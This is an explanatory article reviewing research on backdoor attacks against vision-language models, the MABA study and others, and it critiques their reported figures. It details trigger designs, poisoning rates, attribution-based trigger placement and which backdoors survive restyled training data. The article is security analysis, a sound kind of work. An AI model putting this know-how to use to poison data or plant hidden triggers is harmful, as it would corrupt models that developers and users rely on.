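# Do backdoors in large vision-language models survive domain shift? The MABA study and its evidence

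## What does it mean for a backdoor in a vision-language model to survive domain shift?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model through its training data. The model works as expected on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. Backdoors are a practical concern for large vision-language models (LVLMs), which answer in text when given an image and text, because developers often adapt these models using datasets made by other people.

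The pictures and questions in a collection that an attacker poisons may look or read quite unlike those that users later give the model. Researchers call this mismatch domain shift, and a trigger that works in one setting may do nothing in another. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested how well ten known attacks work under domain shift, then designed their own, the multimodal attribution backdoor attack (MABA). In the version they published in 2025 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, they define the study's main score differently.

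### The parts of the model and what tuning changes

An LVLM has three main parts, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) calls the visual encoder, the language model and the fusion mechanism. The encoder typically cuts the image into small patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows and how it relates to the rest of the image. The language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability. The fusion mechanism consists of layers that connect the two, so that the image vectors can influence those probabilities.

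The connecting layers can be very simple. In LLaVA, the open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), a single trainable matrix converts image vectors into the same form as word vectors, so the language model can process the picture as if it were extra words. OpenFlamingo, the main test model in the study by Liang and colleagues, has more elaborate connecting layers. In *OpenFlamingo* (2023), Gao, Awadalla and colleagues froze an existing vision encoder and language model. They trained almost nothing except a module that condenses the encoder's output and new layers, inserted among those of the language model, that let each word use information from the image.

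Instruction tuning is further training on examples that each pair an image and an instruction with the desired answer. In the notation of *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025), training lowers the sum of −log P(yₗ | x, y₍<ₗ₎) over the tokens of the answer, which raises the probability of each correct token yₗ, given the image and instruction x and the tokens before it. Liang and colleagues train only the connecting layers this way. The vision encoder still produces the same vectors, but the training changes how those vectors and the words of the question affect the answer.

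### How a few examples plant a backdoor

The supplementary material of *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* illustrates the attacks with a photograph of a ski slope. In the ordinary training example, the instruction asks for a description and the answer mentions people skiing or resting on the snow. In the poisoned example for the attack called BadNets, the photograph has a small patch of random noise, and the answer is that there is a banana on the ground. The patch is the trigger, and the banana sentence is the target output, a harmless stand-in for whatever a real attacker would want the model to say.

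The share of training examples that carry the trigger and the target output is the poisoning rate. Most of the domain-shift tests use 5%, so a set of 10,000 examples would contain 500 with a banana in the answer and 9,500 honest ones. Liang and colleagues write the training objective as a sum over each group:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\lambda\sum_{\text{clean}}L\big(f_{\theta}(q,x),\,y\big)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{\text{poisoned}}L\big(f_{\theta}(\hat q,\hat x),\,y^{p}\big)\Big]$$

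Here f is the model and θ its adjustable parameters. An ordinary example consists of a question q, an image x and a correct answer y. Hats mark the question and image of a poisoned example, and yᵖ is the target output. L measures how far the model's answer is from the one in the example, and λ sets the weight of each group. Training looks for parameters with which the model answers ordinary examples correctly and triggered examples with a banana. Because ski slopes and street scenes can occur in both groups, the model learns to associate the banana with the trigger rather than with the content of the picture.

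A developer who tunes a model in the usual way on the mixed set minimises this loss with equal weights on its two sums, without knowing that one of them covers poisoned data.

A backdoor is hard to notice when the model still performs well on images without the trigger. Liang and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. The model scored about 74 before tuning. After tuning on a set poisoned with the BadNets attack, it scored 82.98 on photographs without the trigger, even though the images in the tuning set had an altered style. A developer who checked only captions for trigger-free photographs would have seen an improvement.

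When clean training data are scarce, a backdoored model can produce its target text even without the trigger. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, trained a captioning model on 3,000 clean and 3,000 poisoned examples with a plain two-part loss. The target text appeared for 99.9% of triggered images and 62.7% of images with no trigger. They had to add terms to the loss to stop it from appearing without the trigger. At a 5% poisoning rate, clean examples outnumber poisoned ones nineteen to one, which makes such a high rate of false activation much less likely.

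### What the attacker knows, and what shifts

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what the attacker knows. Here, the attacker builds and poisons the instruction set used to tune the model but does not know what images and questions users will later supply. Liang and colleagues call this a black-box setting, a term that fits the users' data better than the model. Pasting a fixed patch onto pictures requires no access to the model, but DualKey, another of the ten attacks, designs its trigger using the victim model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. An attacker who can only contribute data to a public collection could use the patch but might not be able to use DualKey as tested.

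Oh and colleagues define domain shift as a divergence between P, the distribution of the tuning data, and Q, the distribution of the inputs in use. A visual shift is a large divergence in the images with almost none in the text, a text shift is the reverse, and a joint shift affects both. They found that the answers of LLaVA models got worse as either kind of shift grew, and worse still under joint shift. A model also learns a backdoor from its tuning data, so there is no obvious reason why domain shift wouldn't weaken the backdoor too.

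Liang and colleagues created domain shift by altering the attacker's training data, and left the test photographs unchanged. They produced six altered training sets: an image generator redrew the pictures in two styles, labelled Expressionism and Realism, and a language model shortened or lengthened the questions or the answers. "Realism" here means a muted, detailed rendering, while the matched condition uses the original photographs. The sets with altered answers fall outside the definitions of Oh and colleagues, which cover only inputs.

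Liang and colleagues measured the size of each shift with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They scored the image-text pairs in the original and altered sets, then computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores and ranges from 0 to 1. It was about 0.6 for the restyled images and lower for the altered texts. This measure is indirect because it tracks changes in how well images match their descriptions, so it could miss a change of style that didn't affect the match.

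A backdoor survives domain shift if it keeps working on inputs unlike those in which the model learned the trigger. Heat maps in the supplementary material show a backdoor failing to do so. After BadNets training on expressionist pictures, the patch still set off the backdoor in expressionist pictures but not in the original photographs, where the model responded more to the rest of the scene. The backdoor was still in the model's parameters, but the users' photographs did not activate it.

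### Shifted data and later training are different threats to a backdoor

A backdoor can also disappear because someone retrains the model on clean data and overwrites it, which does not depend on what users' pictures look like. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) explains that earlier poisoning methods left the backdoor in a network's higher layers, where ordinary fine-tuning erases it. The paper's attack plants the backdoor in the first layers to prevent this. Liang and colleagues did no further training after the poisoned tuning, so they did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive retraining on clean data.

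Earlier studies often tested both things at once. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) brought backdoors to deep learning in *BadNets*, with a classifier that mistook stop signs with a sticker for speed-limit signs. After the classifier was retrained on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied backdoors in language models in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* and defined a "Domain Shift" setting, in which the attacker has only a stand-in dataset from another domain. Liang and colleagues' claim to examine backdoors under distribution shift "for the first time" therefore holds only for the instruction tuning of LVLMs.

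Results from Kurita and colleagues show why the two threats need separate tests. The researchers poisoned BERT, a language model, so that rare letter strings such as "cf" would make it classify a negative film review as positive. Then they fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean reviews from the SST-2 dataset. The simplest attack flipped 100% of the negative reviews when the attacker had poisoned with SST-2 itself, or with Yelp or Amazon reviews as a stand-in. With IMDb reviews it flipped only 14.5%, even though those are also film reviews, so a similar subject evidently did not guarantee success. When the researchers repeated the clean fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the Yelp figure dropped from 100% to 25.5%. The mismatch between Yelp and SST-2 was the same in both runs, so the change in fine-tuning caused the drop.

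### How the study scores survival

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the target output. To express how much of it remains under domain shift, Liang and colleagues introduce a score called ASR-G:

$$\text{ASR-G}=\min\left[1+\frac{\text{ASR}_{k}-\text{ASR}_{t}}{\max(\text{ASR}_{k},\text{ASR}_{t})},\;1\right]$$

A score near 1 should mean that the attack generalises well, and a score near 0 that it does not. The CVPR text defines ASRₖ as the success rate on the attacker's dataset and ASRₜ as the rate on the user's. Taken literally, these definitions give the highest score to an attack that works on all of the attacker's inputs and none of the user's. It would score 1 + (1 − 0)/1 = 2, which the cap reduces to 1.

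In the 2024 version, Liang and colleagues measure both rates on the same test images and vary the training data. ASRₖ is the success rate after training on shifted data, and ASRₜ is the rate after training on matched data, which resemble the test images. If the shift lowers the success rate, the formula equals the shifted rate divided by the matched rate. If the shift leaves the rate unchanged or raises it, the value is capped at 1.

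The BadNets results are a good check on the formula. After training on expressionist pictures alone, BadNets succeeded 7.68% of the time on COCO photographs. After training on a mixture of 20% expressionist and 80% original pictures, it succeeded 99.52% of the time, according to the supplementary material, and this figure can stand in for the matched rate. Dividing 7.68 by 99.52 gives 0.077, which agrees with the 0.08 in the CVPR results. The 2024 version lists the same outcome as −0.92 because its formula lacked the leading 1 and so reported the proportion lost. That formula also had no cap at zero loss, so DualKey could score +0.16 after expressionist training, meaning that the shift had helped it. The CVPR version lists that entry as 1.00, which no longer shows the gain.

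Even when read as intended, ASR-G is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well the attack worked to begin with. StyleBkd is a text attack whose trigger is a question reworded in Shakespearean style. For a model trained with shortened questions and tested on Flickr30K, another photograph collection, the supplementary material reports a nearly perfect ASR-G of 0.93 but a success rate of only 23.52%. Dividing the success rate by the ASR-G gives a matched rate of about 25%, so the attack failed on roughly three in four triggered inputs even without domain shift.

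The neighbouring entry, for lengthened questions, lists a success rate of 13.44% and an ASR-G of 0.01. These figures cannot both be right, because the same matched rate would give an ASR-G of about 0.53, and an ASR-G of 0.01 would require a matched rate far above 100%.

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), a later study that moved backdoored models between two question-answering datasets, reports both the success rate on the new data and the change from the old. In the COCO test, BadNets loses more than 80 percentage points, while StyleBkd loses fewer than 2. StyleBkd's success rate after the move is only 23.52%, however, so it was already low before.

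## Which backdoors still work when the poisoned data differ from users' data?

A backdoor can score well on ASR-G even if its success rate was low to begin with, so the success rates better show which backdoors survive. Liang and colleagues measured these rates on COCO and Flickr30K, using OpenFlamingo models they had tuned on captioning data. Most image triggers stopped working reliably when the training pictures had a different style, but most text triggers kept working when the training questions had different wording.

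### The altered training sets and the ten attacks

The six altered training sets keep the content of the original examples but change how it is presented. The image generator ran at medium strength, so a ski slope is still recognisable after restyling. In the set with shortened questions, the language model turned "What scene is depicted in this picture?" into "Describe the picture." In the set with lengthened questions, it turned the same question into a request for key elements and overall atmosphere. For the answers, it was prompted to write either a summary of at most 20 words or a version at least 100 words longer.

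The Kolmogorov–Smirnov values for the six shifts range from 0.137 to 0.604. The two restyled sets have the largest values, 0.604 and 0.597, so by this measure Expressionism and Realism are almost equally far from the original photographs.

The ten attacks fall into three classes according to how the attacker makes the trigger. Static attacks add the same kind of pattern regardless of the input or the model. BadNets and Blended add it to images. In text, TextBadNets scatters rare letter strings such as "cf" through the question, and AddSent inserts the sentence "I view films".

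Content-aware attacks derive the trigger from the input. WaNet slightly warps the picture, so the model has to detect a distortion of whatever the picture shows. LowFrequency changes the broad, gradual variations in brightness and colour, and StyleBkd rewords the question.

Model-adaptive attacks use a model to optimise the trigger. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of characters, many of them punctuation marks, that pushes a language model towards a chosen answer. InputAware trains a generator that produces a pattern for each image. DualKey combines an optimised image patch with extra words in the question. The researchers used CLIP to optimise that patch to match the sentence "This is a yellow banana". OpenFlamingo's vision encoder also comes from CLIP, so the trigger was fitted to part of the victim model.

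### Restyled training pictures defeat most image triggers

The table lists success rates (in percent) on COCO photographs. The matched rates come from the 2024 version of the study because the CVPR version shows them only in a chart.

| Attack | Class | Matched | Expressionism | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | static | 99.52 | 7.68 | 14.32 |
| Blended | static | 99.82 | 99.20 | 98.42 |
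| LowFrequency | content-aware | 90.52 | 51.48 | 1.00 |
| WaNet | content-aware | 70.22 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| InputAware | model-adaptive | 53.20 | 32.70 | 7.50 |
| DualKey | model-adaptive | 76.72 | 97.36 | 39.94 |

Blended is the only attack that kept working after both kinds of restyling. BadNets was almost as reliable on matched data, but its success rate fell by more than 85 percentage points in each test. The CIDEr score on trigger-free COCO photographs was only about 7% lower after expressionist training than after matched training, so the drop was not caused by the model getting worse in general.

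The CVPR results list an ASR-G of 0.73 for LowFrequency on COCO after expressionist training, but dividing 51.48 by 90.52 gives about 0.57. A score of 0.73 would need a matched rate of about 70.5%. The other eleven COCO scores in the table agree with the matched rates above, so this looks like an isolated error. It makes LowFrequency seem more robust than it was.

Liang and colleagues say results were generally worse after Realism training because Realism differs more from the original photographs. Their own measurements give little support for this, since the two restyled sets have nearly the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov value. BadNets also did somewhat better after Realism training than after expressionist training, on both COCO and Flickr30K. Realism may well disturb some triggers more than others, but distance from the original photographs doesn't explain the results on its own.

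An image patch can also fail without a deliberate domain shift. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested 12 attacks on two other vision-language models. When the target output was a refusal to answer, the patch attack succeeded on 0.0% of triggered inputs to LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 97.3% for Blended. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 5.2% and 64.3%. These results are not directly comparable with those for OpenFlamingo, because the benchmark trained all of the models' parameters and used a poisoning rate of about 1%, lower than in the domain-shift tests. Still, the gap suggests that Blended is easier for a model to learn, which could partly explain why it survives restyling.

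### Most text triggers survive new wording

To test question shift, the researchers trained with shortened or lengthened questions and planted only text triggers. According to the supplementary material, GCG succeeded on at least 99.12% of triggered Flickr30K inputs after either kind of training, and GCG*, a longer version, succeeded on all of them. TextBadNets succeeded on 97.32% after training with lengthened questions and 99.12% after training with shortened ones. StyleBkd did badly, but it was weak even without the shift.

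Liang and colleagues attribute GCG's success to special characters, which are rare in ordinary training data and therefore easy to associate with the banana. The question-shift results are weak evidence for this, because AddSent, whose trigger is three common English words, still succeeded 96.93% and 97.53% of the time. At a 5% poisoning rate, almost any fixed insertion seems to work.

Better evidence comes from a test without domain shift at a 0.5% poisoning rate. A six-character GCG trigger succeeded more than 99% of the time, compared with 4.78% for a six-character TextBadNets trigger. But letter strings like "cf" are also rare, and only the GCG trigger was optimised, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference came from the unusual symbols and how much from the search that found them.

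The study reports no results for purely textual triggers after training on restyled pictures. Such triggers might still work well, because the trigger would be the same in training and in use. *BackdoorVLM* also found that when a backdoor has both a text and an image trigger, the text usually dominates. But the tests on OpenFlamingo show only that text triggers still work when the questions and answers change.

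### Altered answers help some attacks and harm others

Altering the answers leaves the training images and questions unchanged. According to the CVPR text, this has a positive effect on "the generalizability of all attacks". The results show little or no harm to many attacks. On Flickr30K, Blended, AddSent and both versions of GCG succeeded more than 99% of the time with either set of answers. WaNet succeeded 97.23% and 96.25% of the time, well above its matched rate of 70.22% on COCO.

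The claim is still too broad, and StyleBkd is the clearest exception. Its success rate on Flickr30K fell from about 25% to 4.99% with one set of altered answers and to 0.49% with the other. InputAware rose to 78.81% with one set and fell to 26.11% with the other. The ASR-G of 0.54 for the lower figure implies a success rate of about 48% on matched data, so the attack gained about 30 points in one test and lost about 22 in the other. The 2024 version also lists a success rate of 2.20% for DualKey in one of the answer-shift tests. DualKey is missing from the later Flickr30K table, and BadNets is missing from all the answer-shift results.

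It is also unclear which set of answers helped InputAware. The CVPR text highlights its improvement after training on shortened answers, but the Flickr30K table shows it improving with lengthened answers and declining with shortened ones. For StyleBkd, the text and table in the supplementary material assign the two rates to opposite sets. The column labels appear to have been swapped between the 2024 and CVPR versions. Whichever labels are correct, the results contradict the claim that all attacks benefit, because StyleBkd did worse with both sets and InputAware did worse with one. But until the labels are settled, the results can't support firm conclusions about whether short or long answers are better for an attacker.

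### A few original photographs revive BadNets

The failure of BadNets was puzzling because Blended, another static attack, had survived. To investigate, Liang and colleagues mixed restyled and original examples in different proportions and trained a model on each mixture. The next table shows success rates on COCO photographs, in percent, for each share of restyled examples.

| Attack and style | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
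|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Expressionism | 99.52 | 99.22 | 98.58 | 92.63 | 87.56 | 7.68 |
| BadNets, Realism | 99.50 | 93.76 | 91.30 | 85.96 | 44.50 | 14.32 |
| LowFrequency, Expressionism | 90.52 | 92.72 | 90.82 | 90.08 | 76.72 | 51.48 |
| LowFrequency, Realism | 90.50 | 91.66 | 82.30 | 76.70 | 66.90 | 1.00 |
| WaNet, Expressionism | 83.18 | 45.22 | 11.40 | 3.38 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| WaNet, Realism | 88.28 | 67.12 | 6.28 | 1.66 | 1.04 | 0.86 |
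| DualKey, Expressionism | 1.20 | 30.14 | 55.76 | 63.96 | 99.34 | 97.36 |
| DualKey, Realism | 29.14 | 16.92 | 91.20 | 60.02 | 1.24 | 39.94 |

Restoring 2% of the original data raised BadNets from 7.68% to 87.56% in the expressionist set and from 14.32% to 44.50% in the Realism set. The recovery was stronger on Flickr30K, reaching 98.30% and 68.10% respectively. If the researchers spread the poisoned examples evenly, only about 0.1% of the training set, or ten examples in 10,000, were original photographs with the patch. They do not describe how they distributed the poisoned examples, so the true number could be different.

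They conclude that the patch itself is not the problem, which seems right. The model can learn to recognise the patch in photographs from very little relevant data. But when every training picture has the same artificial style, the model may learn to respond to the patch only in pictures of that style.

The results with mixed data are another reason to doubt that Realism is simply further from the photographs than Expressionism. BadNets did better in the Realism set with no original data, but much better in the expressionist set with 2% original data. If one style were consistently the harder test, this order would not reverse.

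WaNet needs a much larger share of original data than BadNets to work. When a fifth of the data were original, its success rate was 11.40% if the rest were expressionist and 6.28% if the rest were in the Realism style. Blended's success rate on COCO was at least 97% in every mixture. InputAware was weak throughout, with a success rate of about 55% when 20% of the data were expressionist, between 13% and 34% in the other expressionist mixtures, and below 8% in the Realism mixtures.

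In the first column, the figures for BadNets and LowFrequency in the 20% expressionist mixture (99.52% and 90.52%) are identical to their matched rates. The earlier version listed 98.20% and 94.24%, so someone may have copied the matched rates there by mistake. Both sets of figures lead to the same conclusion about a mixture that is mostly original data.

DualKey's results are much harder to interpret. The attack succeeded 76.72% of the time after fully matched training and 97.36% after fully expressionist training, but only 1.20% when 20% of the training pictures were expressionist. In the Realism mixtures, its success rate dropped from 91.20% to 1.24% between the 80% and 98% columns, then rose to 39.94%. It's hard to see how style could produce this sequence. If the model relied mainly on DualKey's added words, as *BackdoorVLM*'s finding about text triggers would suggest, restyling the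 pictures should have made little difference.

Random variation between training runs is a more likely explanation. Repeating the runs with different random settings could show how large that variation is, but neither the paper nor its supplementary material reports repeated runs or error bars. DualKey's ASR-G values of 1.00 for Expressionism and 0.54 for Realism are therefore weak evidence. The collapse of BadNets is better supported because it appeared with both styles and on both test collections, and the success rate fell fairly steadily as the share of original data shrank.

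### Two explanations for the pattern

Liang and colleagues draw two general lessons from these tests. First, a trigger survives domain shift better if it has a distinctive pattern and does not depend on a particular model or kind of data. Second, the trigger and the ordinary content of the picture both influence the answer, so the trigger determines it more often when the model relies less on that content.

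The lesson about independence fits Blended, which survived, and WaNet, which did not, but BadNets and GCG are harder to reconcile with it. BadNets uses a patch that depends on neither the model nor the picture, yet it failed. GCG needs a model's gradients, yet it was among the most robust text attacks. The researchers explain both results by how distinctive the triggers are, but they give no independent measure of distinctiveness, so a trigger could be called distinctive just because it worked. BadNets' patch of random noise, for example, is arguably easier to see than Blended's faint overlay.

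Another possible explanation is that Blended's trigger is both fixed and spread across the whole image, so the vision encoder receives some of it everywhere. Wide coverage alone doesn't seem to be enough, because WaNet and LowFrequency also affect large areas and did badly. Blended is the only one of the six image attacks with both properties, so only one example supports this explanation.

The heat maps for BadNets provide the most direct evidence that the trigger competes with the rest of the image. The researchers made them with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the model's output changes. The maps show the model responding more strongly to the scene than to the patch, as the competition account predicts, but they cover only a few images and one attack. The study includes no maps for Blended, which would show whether a surviving trigger reduces the influence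 of the scene.

The analysis of CLIP scores is less direct. For four attacks, Liang and colleagues compared how much the altered answers changed the image-text match in clean and poisoned examples. The match declined more in the clean examples for InputAware, DualKey and WaNet, with total differences of 94.15, 28.82 and 15.75. For StyleBkd, the total was −269.22. They interpret the positive totals as a sign that the model would favour the trigger over clean content, and they attribute StyleBkd's failure to its negative total.

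These totals come from CLIP's scores of the data, and CLIP is not the model that learned the backdoor. They are also sums over as many as 20,000 examples, so InputAware's total corresponds to an average difference of only about 0.005. A positive total did not guarantee success, since DualKey had one but its attack success rate was 2.20% in the 2024 version. The researchers cite Blended as the best illustration of competition, but it is not one of the four attacks they analysed.

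The image-corruption test measures whether the results extend beyond pictures restyled by an image generator. It applies random noise, motion blur, changed brightness and snow, four corruptions from the standard robustness benchmark ImageNet-C. Blended succeeded between 95% and 100% of the time. InputAware stayed between 22% and 24%, less than half its matched rate. LowFrequency reached 50% with motion blur but 14% with changed brightness and 3% with noise or snow.

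Blended's robustness therefore extends beyond the two artistic styles. But the test included only these three attacks, and Blended was the only one with a fixed trigger. BadNets, which also uses a fixed trigger, was not included, so the test cannot show whether fixed triggers in general withstand corruption or whether Blended is a special case. MABA was not included either, so the only evidence of its performance under domain shift comes from the restyled pictures.

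## How does MABA choose and place its trigger, and how much does that help?

Liang and colleagues designed MABA using lessons from the ten existing attacks. They wanted a trigger that stands out in any kind of picture and competes with the content that supports the correct answer, so MABA places yellow ovals over the image regions that matter most to that answer. Under domain shift, MABA kept far more of its success rate than BadNets did on two of three models, though less than Blended. No experiment in the study separates the effect of the placement from that of the ovals.

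### The ovals and the symbols

The researchers chose a yellow oval as the trigger because it is easy to detect and because vision-language models have a "shape bias", a tendency to recognise things by outline rather than texture. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, tested one large oval in the centre of every picture. MABA instead places a repeating grid of small, semi-transparent ovals only in the regions it selects. A large region can contain many ovals, whereas BadNets adds a single small patch.

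The CVPR text cites BadNets and LowFrequency as examples of effective patterns that don't depend on a particular image or model. They are odd examples to follow, since both mostly stopped working after Realism training.

MABA* also puts a trigger in the question. According to the CVPR text, a language model identifies the important words, and the attack inserts rare symbols such as braces and asterisks beside them. The supplementary material gives a simpler algorithm, in which a grammar tool labels each word's part of speech and the attack encloses every noun, verb, adjective, adverb and pronoun in symbols. "Describe the following image" becomes "{Describe} the {following} [\*image\*]". This rule does not measure how much any word affects the answer, so the "attribution" in the attack's name applies only to the image.

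### How attribution selects regions

Attribution methods find which parts of an input most influence a model's output. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, turned this into a problem of choosing a small set of image regions, and MABA borrows their method. They divide a picture into regions and give each possible set S a score F(S), which adds up four things:

- how confident the model is about the selected regions
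- how much the regions differ from one another
- how well they match the meaning that the method is trying to explain
- how poorly the rest of the picture matches that meaning without them

The score has diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. Let A be a set of regions, B a larger set that contains A, and r a region outside B. Then:

$$F(A\cup\{r\})-F(A)\;\ge\;F(B\cup\{r\})-F(B)$$

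For instance, a dog's head might add 0.4 to the score when nothing else is selected, but only 0.1 once the dog's body is selected, because the body already makes the dog recognisable.

This property allows a quick, greedy search. The method starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. Choosing 5 of 25 regions this way takes 115 evaluations, whereas checking every set of five would take 53,130. If adding a region also never lowers the score, the greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for that number of regions. Chen and colleagues prove that their score has both properties, assuming that each added region contributes to the explanation.

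The guarantee covers the explanation score, not how well a backdoor works. Chen and colleagues tested the method on photographs of faces and birds, for example by removing the selected regions and measuring how much a classifier's confidence fell. They did not use it to place triggers.

Liang and colleagues adapted the method in two ways. They stop adding regions when another one would barely raise the score, instead of fixing the number in advance. They also combine the question and an answer into one text and use CLIP, as the explanatory model, to score how well the image matches it. The selected regions are therefore the ones that affect CLIP's score, and the victim model may rely on others when it generates its answer. This step helps the attacker because it requires no access to the victim model.

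### Where the trigger goes

MABA runs the selection twice for each picture, once with the correct answer and once with the target output. Each run produces a mask, which is a map of the selected regions. The ovals go where the mask for the correct answer, mᶜ, does not overlap the mask for the target output, mᵖ:

$$m=m^{c}-(m^{c}\cap m^{p})$$

For example, in a photograph of a dog with a yellow ball, next to a yellow sign, the method might select regions 1 and 2 (the dog) and 3 and 4 (the ball) for the correct answer, "a dog with a ball". For an answer about a banana, it might select the yellow regions, 3 and 4 (the ball) and 5 (the sign). Removing these from the first selection leaves regions 1 and 2, so the ovals cover the dog.

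The idea follows from the explanation that the trigger and the scene compete. If the ovals partly hide the dog while the training answer mentions a banana, the model should learn to give the ovals more weight than the dog. The ovals don't cover the ball and the sign, so the parts of the image that already resemble the target stay visible.

The procedure requires a correct answer for each picture. The attacker has one for every training example, and the COCO and Flickr30K test photographs come with captions. But to trigger the backdoor in a new photograph, an attacker would first have to write or generate a caption.

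### The reported gain depends heavily on the model

The CVPR abstract reports that MABA raises generalisation by 36.4%. This is a gain of 36.4 points on a 100-point scale, from an average ASR-G of 0.318 for BadNets to 0.682 for MABA. An intermediate preprint that already included MABA presents the same averages as a relative improvement of 114.5%.

The researchers tested three LVLMs (OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2) with two styles, which gives six scores per attack, but the printed averages mistakenly include only the first five. The next table adds the average of all six. It also swaps the style headings from the CVPR table, because that table lists DualKey on OpenFlamingo at 1.00 for Realism and 0.54 for Expressionism, the opposite of the paper's earlier results. E stands for Expressionism and R for Realism.

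| Attack | OpenFlamingo E / R | Otter E / R | BLIP-2 E / R | Printed mean | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.01 | 0.318 | 0.267 |
| MABA | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.682 | 0.612 |
| DualKey | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 0.56 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| MABA* | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.834 | 0.720 |
| Blended | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.986 | 0.985 |

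Using all six scores, MABA gains 34.5 points over BadNets, and MABA* gains 18.2 points over DualKey instead of the reported 19.6. These corrections are small compared with the differences between models. On OpenFlamingo and Otter, the average is 0.16 for BadNets and 0.80 for MABA. On BLIP-2, MABA loses about three-quarters of its success rate under domain shift.

BadNets' score of 0.94 on BLIP-2 looks like an anomaly, because its other five scores are below 0.2. If the true value were close to the 0.01 in the neighbouring BLIP-2 result, MABA's average gain would be about 50 points. A mistake in this entry would therefore have made MABA look less effective than it was.

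Otter adds little independent evidence. As tested, it had the same type of vision encoder and the same language model as OpenFlamingo, and each attack's scores on the two models differ by at most 0.03. The results are better described as a success on one kind of model and a failure on another.

Liang and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 is more robust because tuning changes fewer of its parameters. But Blended still reached scores of 0.98 on BLIP-2, so this did not protect it from every backdoor. After matched training in the 2024 version, BadNets succeeded on 99.72% of triggered inputs to BLIP-2 and DualKey on 99.92%, so the model readily learned both backdoors. Some BLIP-2 runs look unstable, however. For example, after training with the LowFrequency attack, the model's CIDEr score on ordinary photographs was only 1.21.

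MABA*'s gain over DualKey is also hard to interpret. On OpenFlamingo and Otter, it comes entirely from Realism, the style in which DualKey's results were erratic. The questions did not change in this test, so MABA*'s symbols were equally familiar in training and in use. If the text trigger dominates here, as it usually did in *BackdoorVLM*, the symbols alone might account for the perfect scores. DualKey's text trigger in the 2024 version was a much less distinctive one, the ordinary word "Consider". The study reports no results for MABA*'s symbols without the ovals.

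### Blended is more robust but may be easier to see

Blended averages 0.985, well above both MABA and MABA*. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a fixed pattern over the whole image "limits stealth" and that MABA's trigger is easier to conceal because its position changes.

The only measurement supporting this argument is in the 2024 version, which reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of several attacks. PSNR compares an altered image with the original pixel by pixel, in decibels (dB), and a higher value means less distortion. In the tests at low poisoning rates, Blended scored 14.16 dB and the single central oval 23.20 dB. This gap of about 9 dB means the oval's average squared pixel error was about one-eighth of Blended's.

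These figures describe the old oval. MABA's grid could cover more or less of a picture, depending on the regions selected, and the researchers give no PSNR for it. PSNR is also a poor guide to what people notice because it averages the error over the whole image. A bright oval in the middle of a photograph changes fewer pixels than a faint overlay, but it may attract more attention. MABA's ovals are meant to be distinctive and often cover the main subject, and MABA* leaves braces and asterisks in the question. The researchers did not test whether people would notice any of this.

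### The claim of 97% success at a 0.2% poisoning rate

The abstract also says that MABA achieves "a 97% success rate at a 0.2% poisoning rate". This result comes from a separate experiment, for which the researchers combined two public collections with their own altered data into a training set of 350,000 examples. At 0.2%, about 700 of them were poisoned. The table shows the success rates, in percent, at this poisoning rate.

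| Attack | COCO | Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|
| MABA* | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| Blended | 99.48 | 98.81 |
| MABA | 95.32 | 94.31 |
| BadNets | 81.32 | 64.93 |
| LowFrequency | 76.52 | 96.25 |

The claim holds for MABA*, but MABA fell slightly short on both collections. Blended also exceeded 97%, so the result is not unique to the new attacks. MABA's advantage over BadNets disappeared as the poisoning rate rose. At a rate of 1%, BadNets succeeded on 99.86% of triggered COCO photographs, compared with 98.06% for MABA.

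This experiment is a weaker test of domain shift than the one with restyled pictures. The training set included altered data, but it also drew on large public collections, and a small share of original photographs had already been enough to make BadNets effective again. Although the poisoning rate was only 0.5%, the number of poisoned examples was fairly large, at 1,750 out of 350,000. The altered training sets seem to have had about 20,000 examples each, so the same rate would give only about 100. This difference is one likely reason BadNets succeeded 97.48% of the time in this experiment but only 24.12% of the time at the same rate on matched data in the 2024 version.

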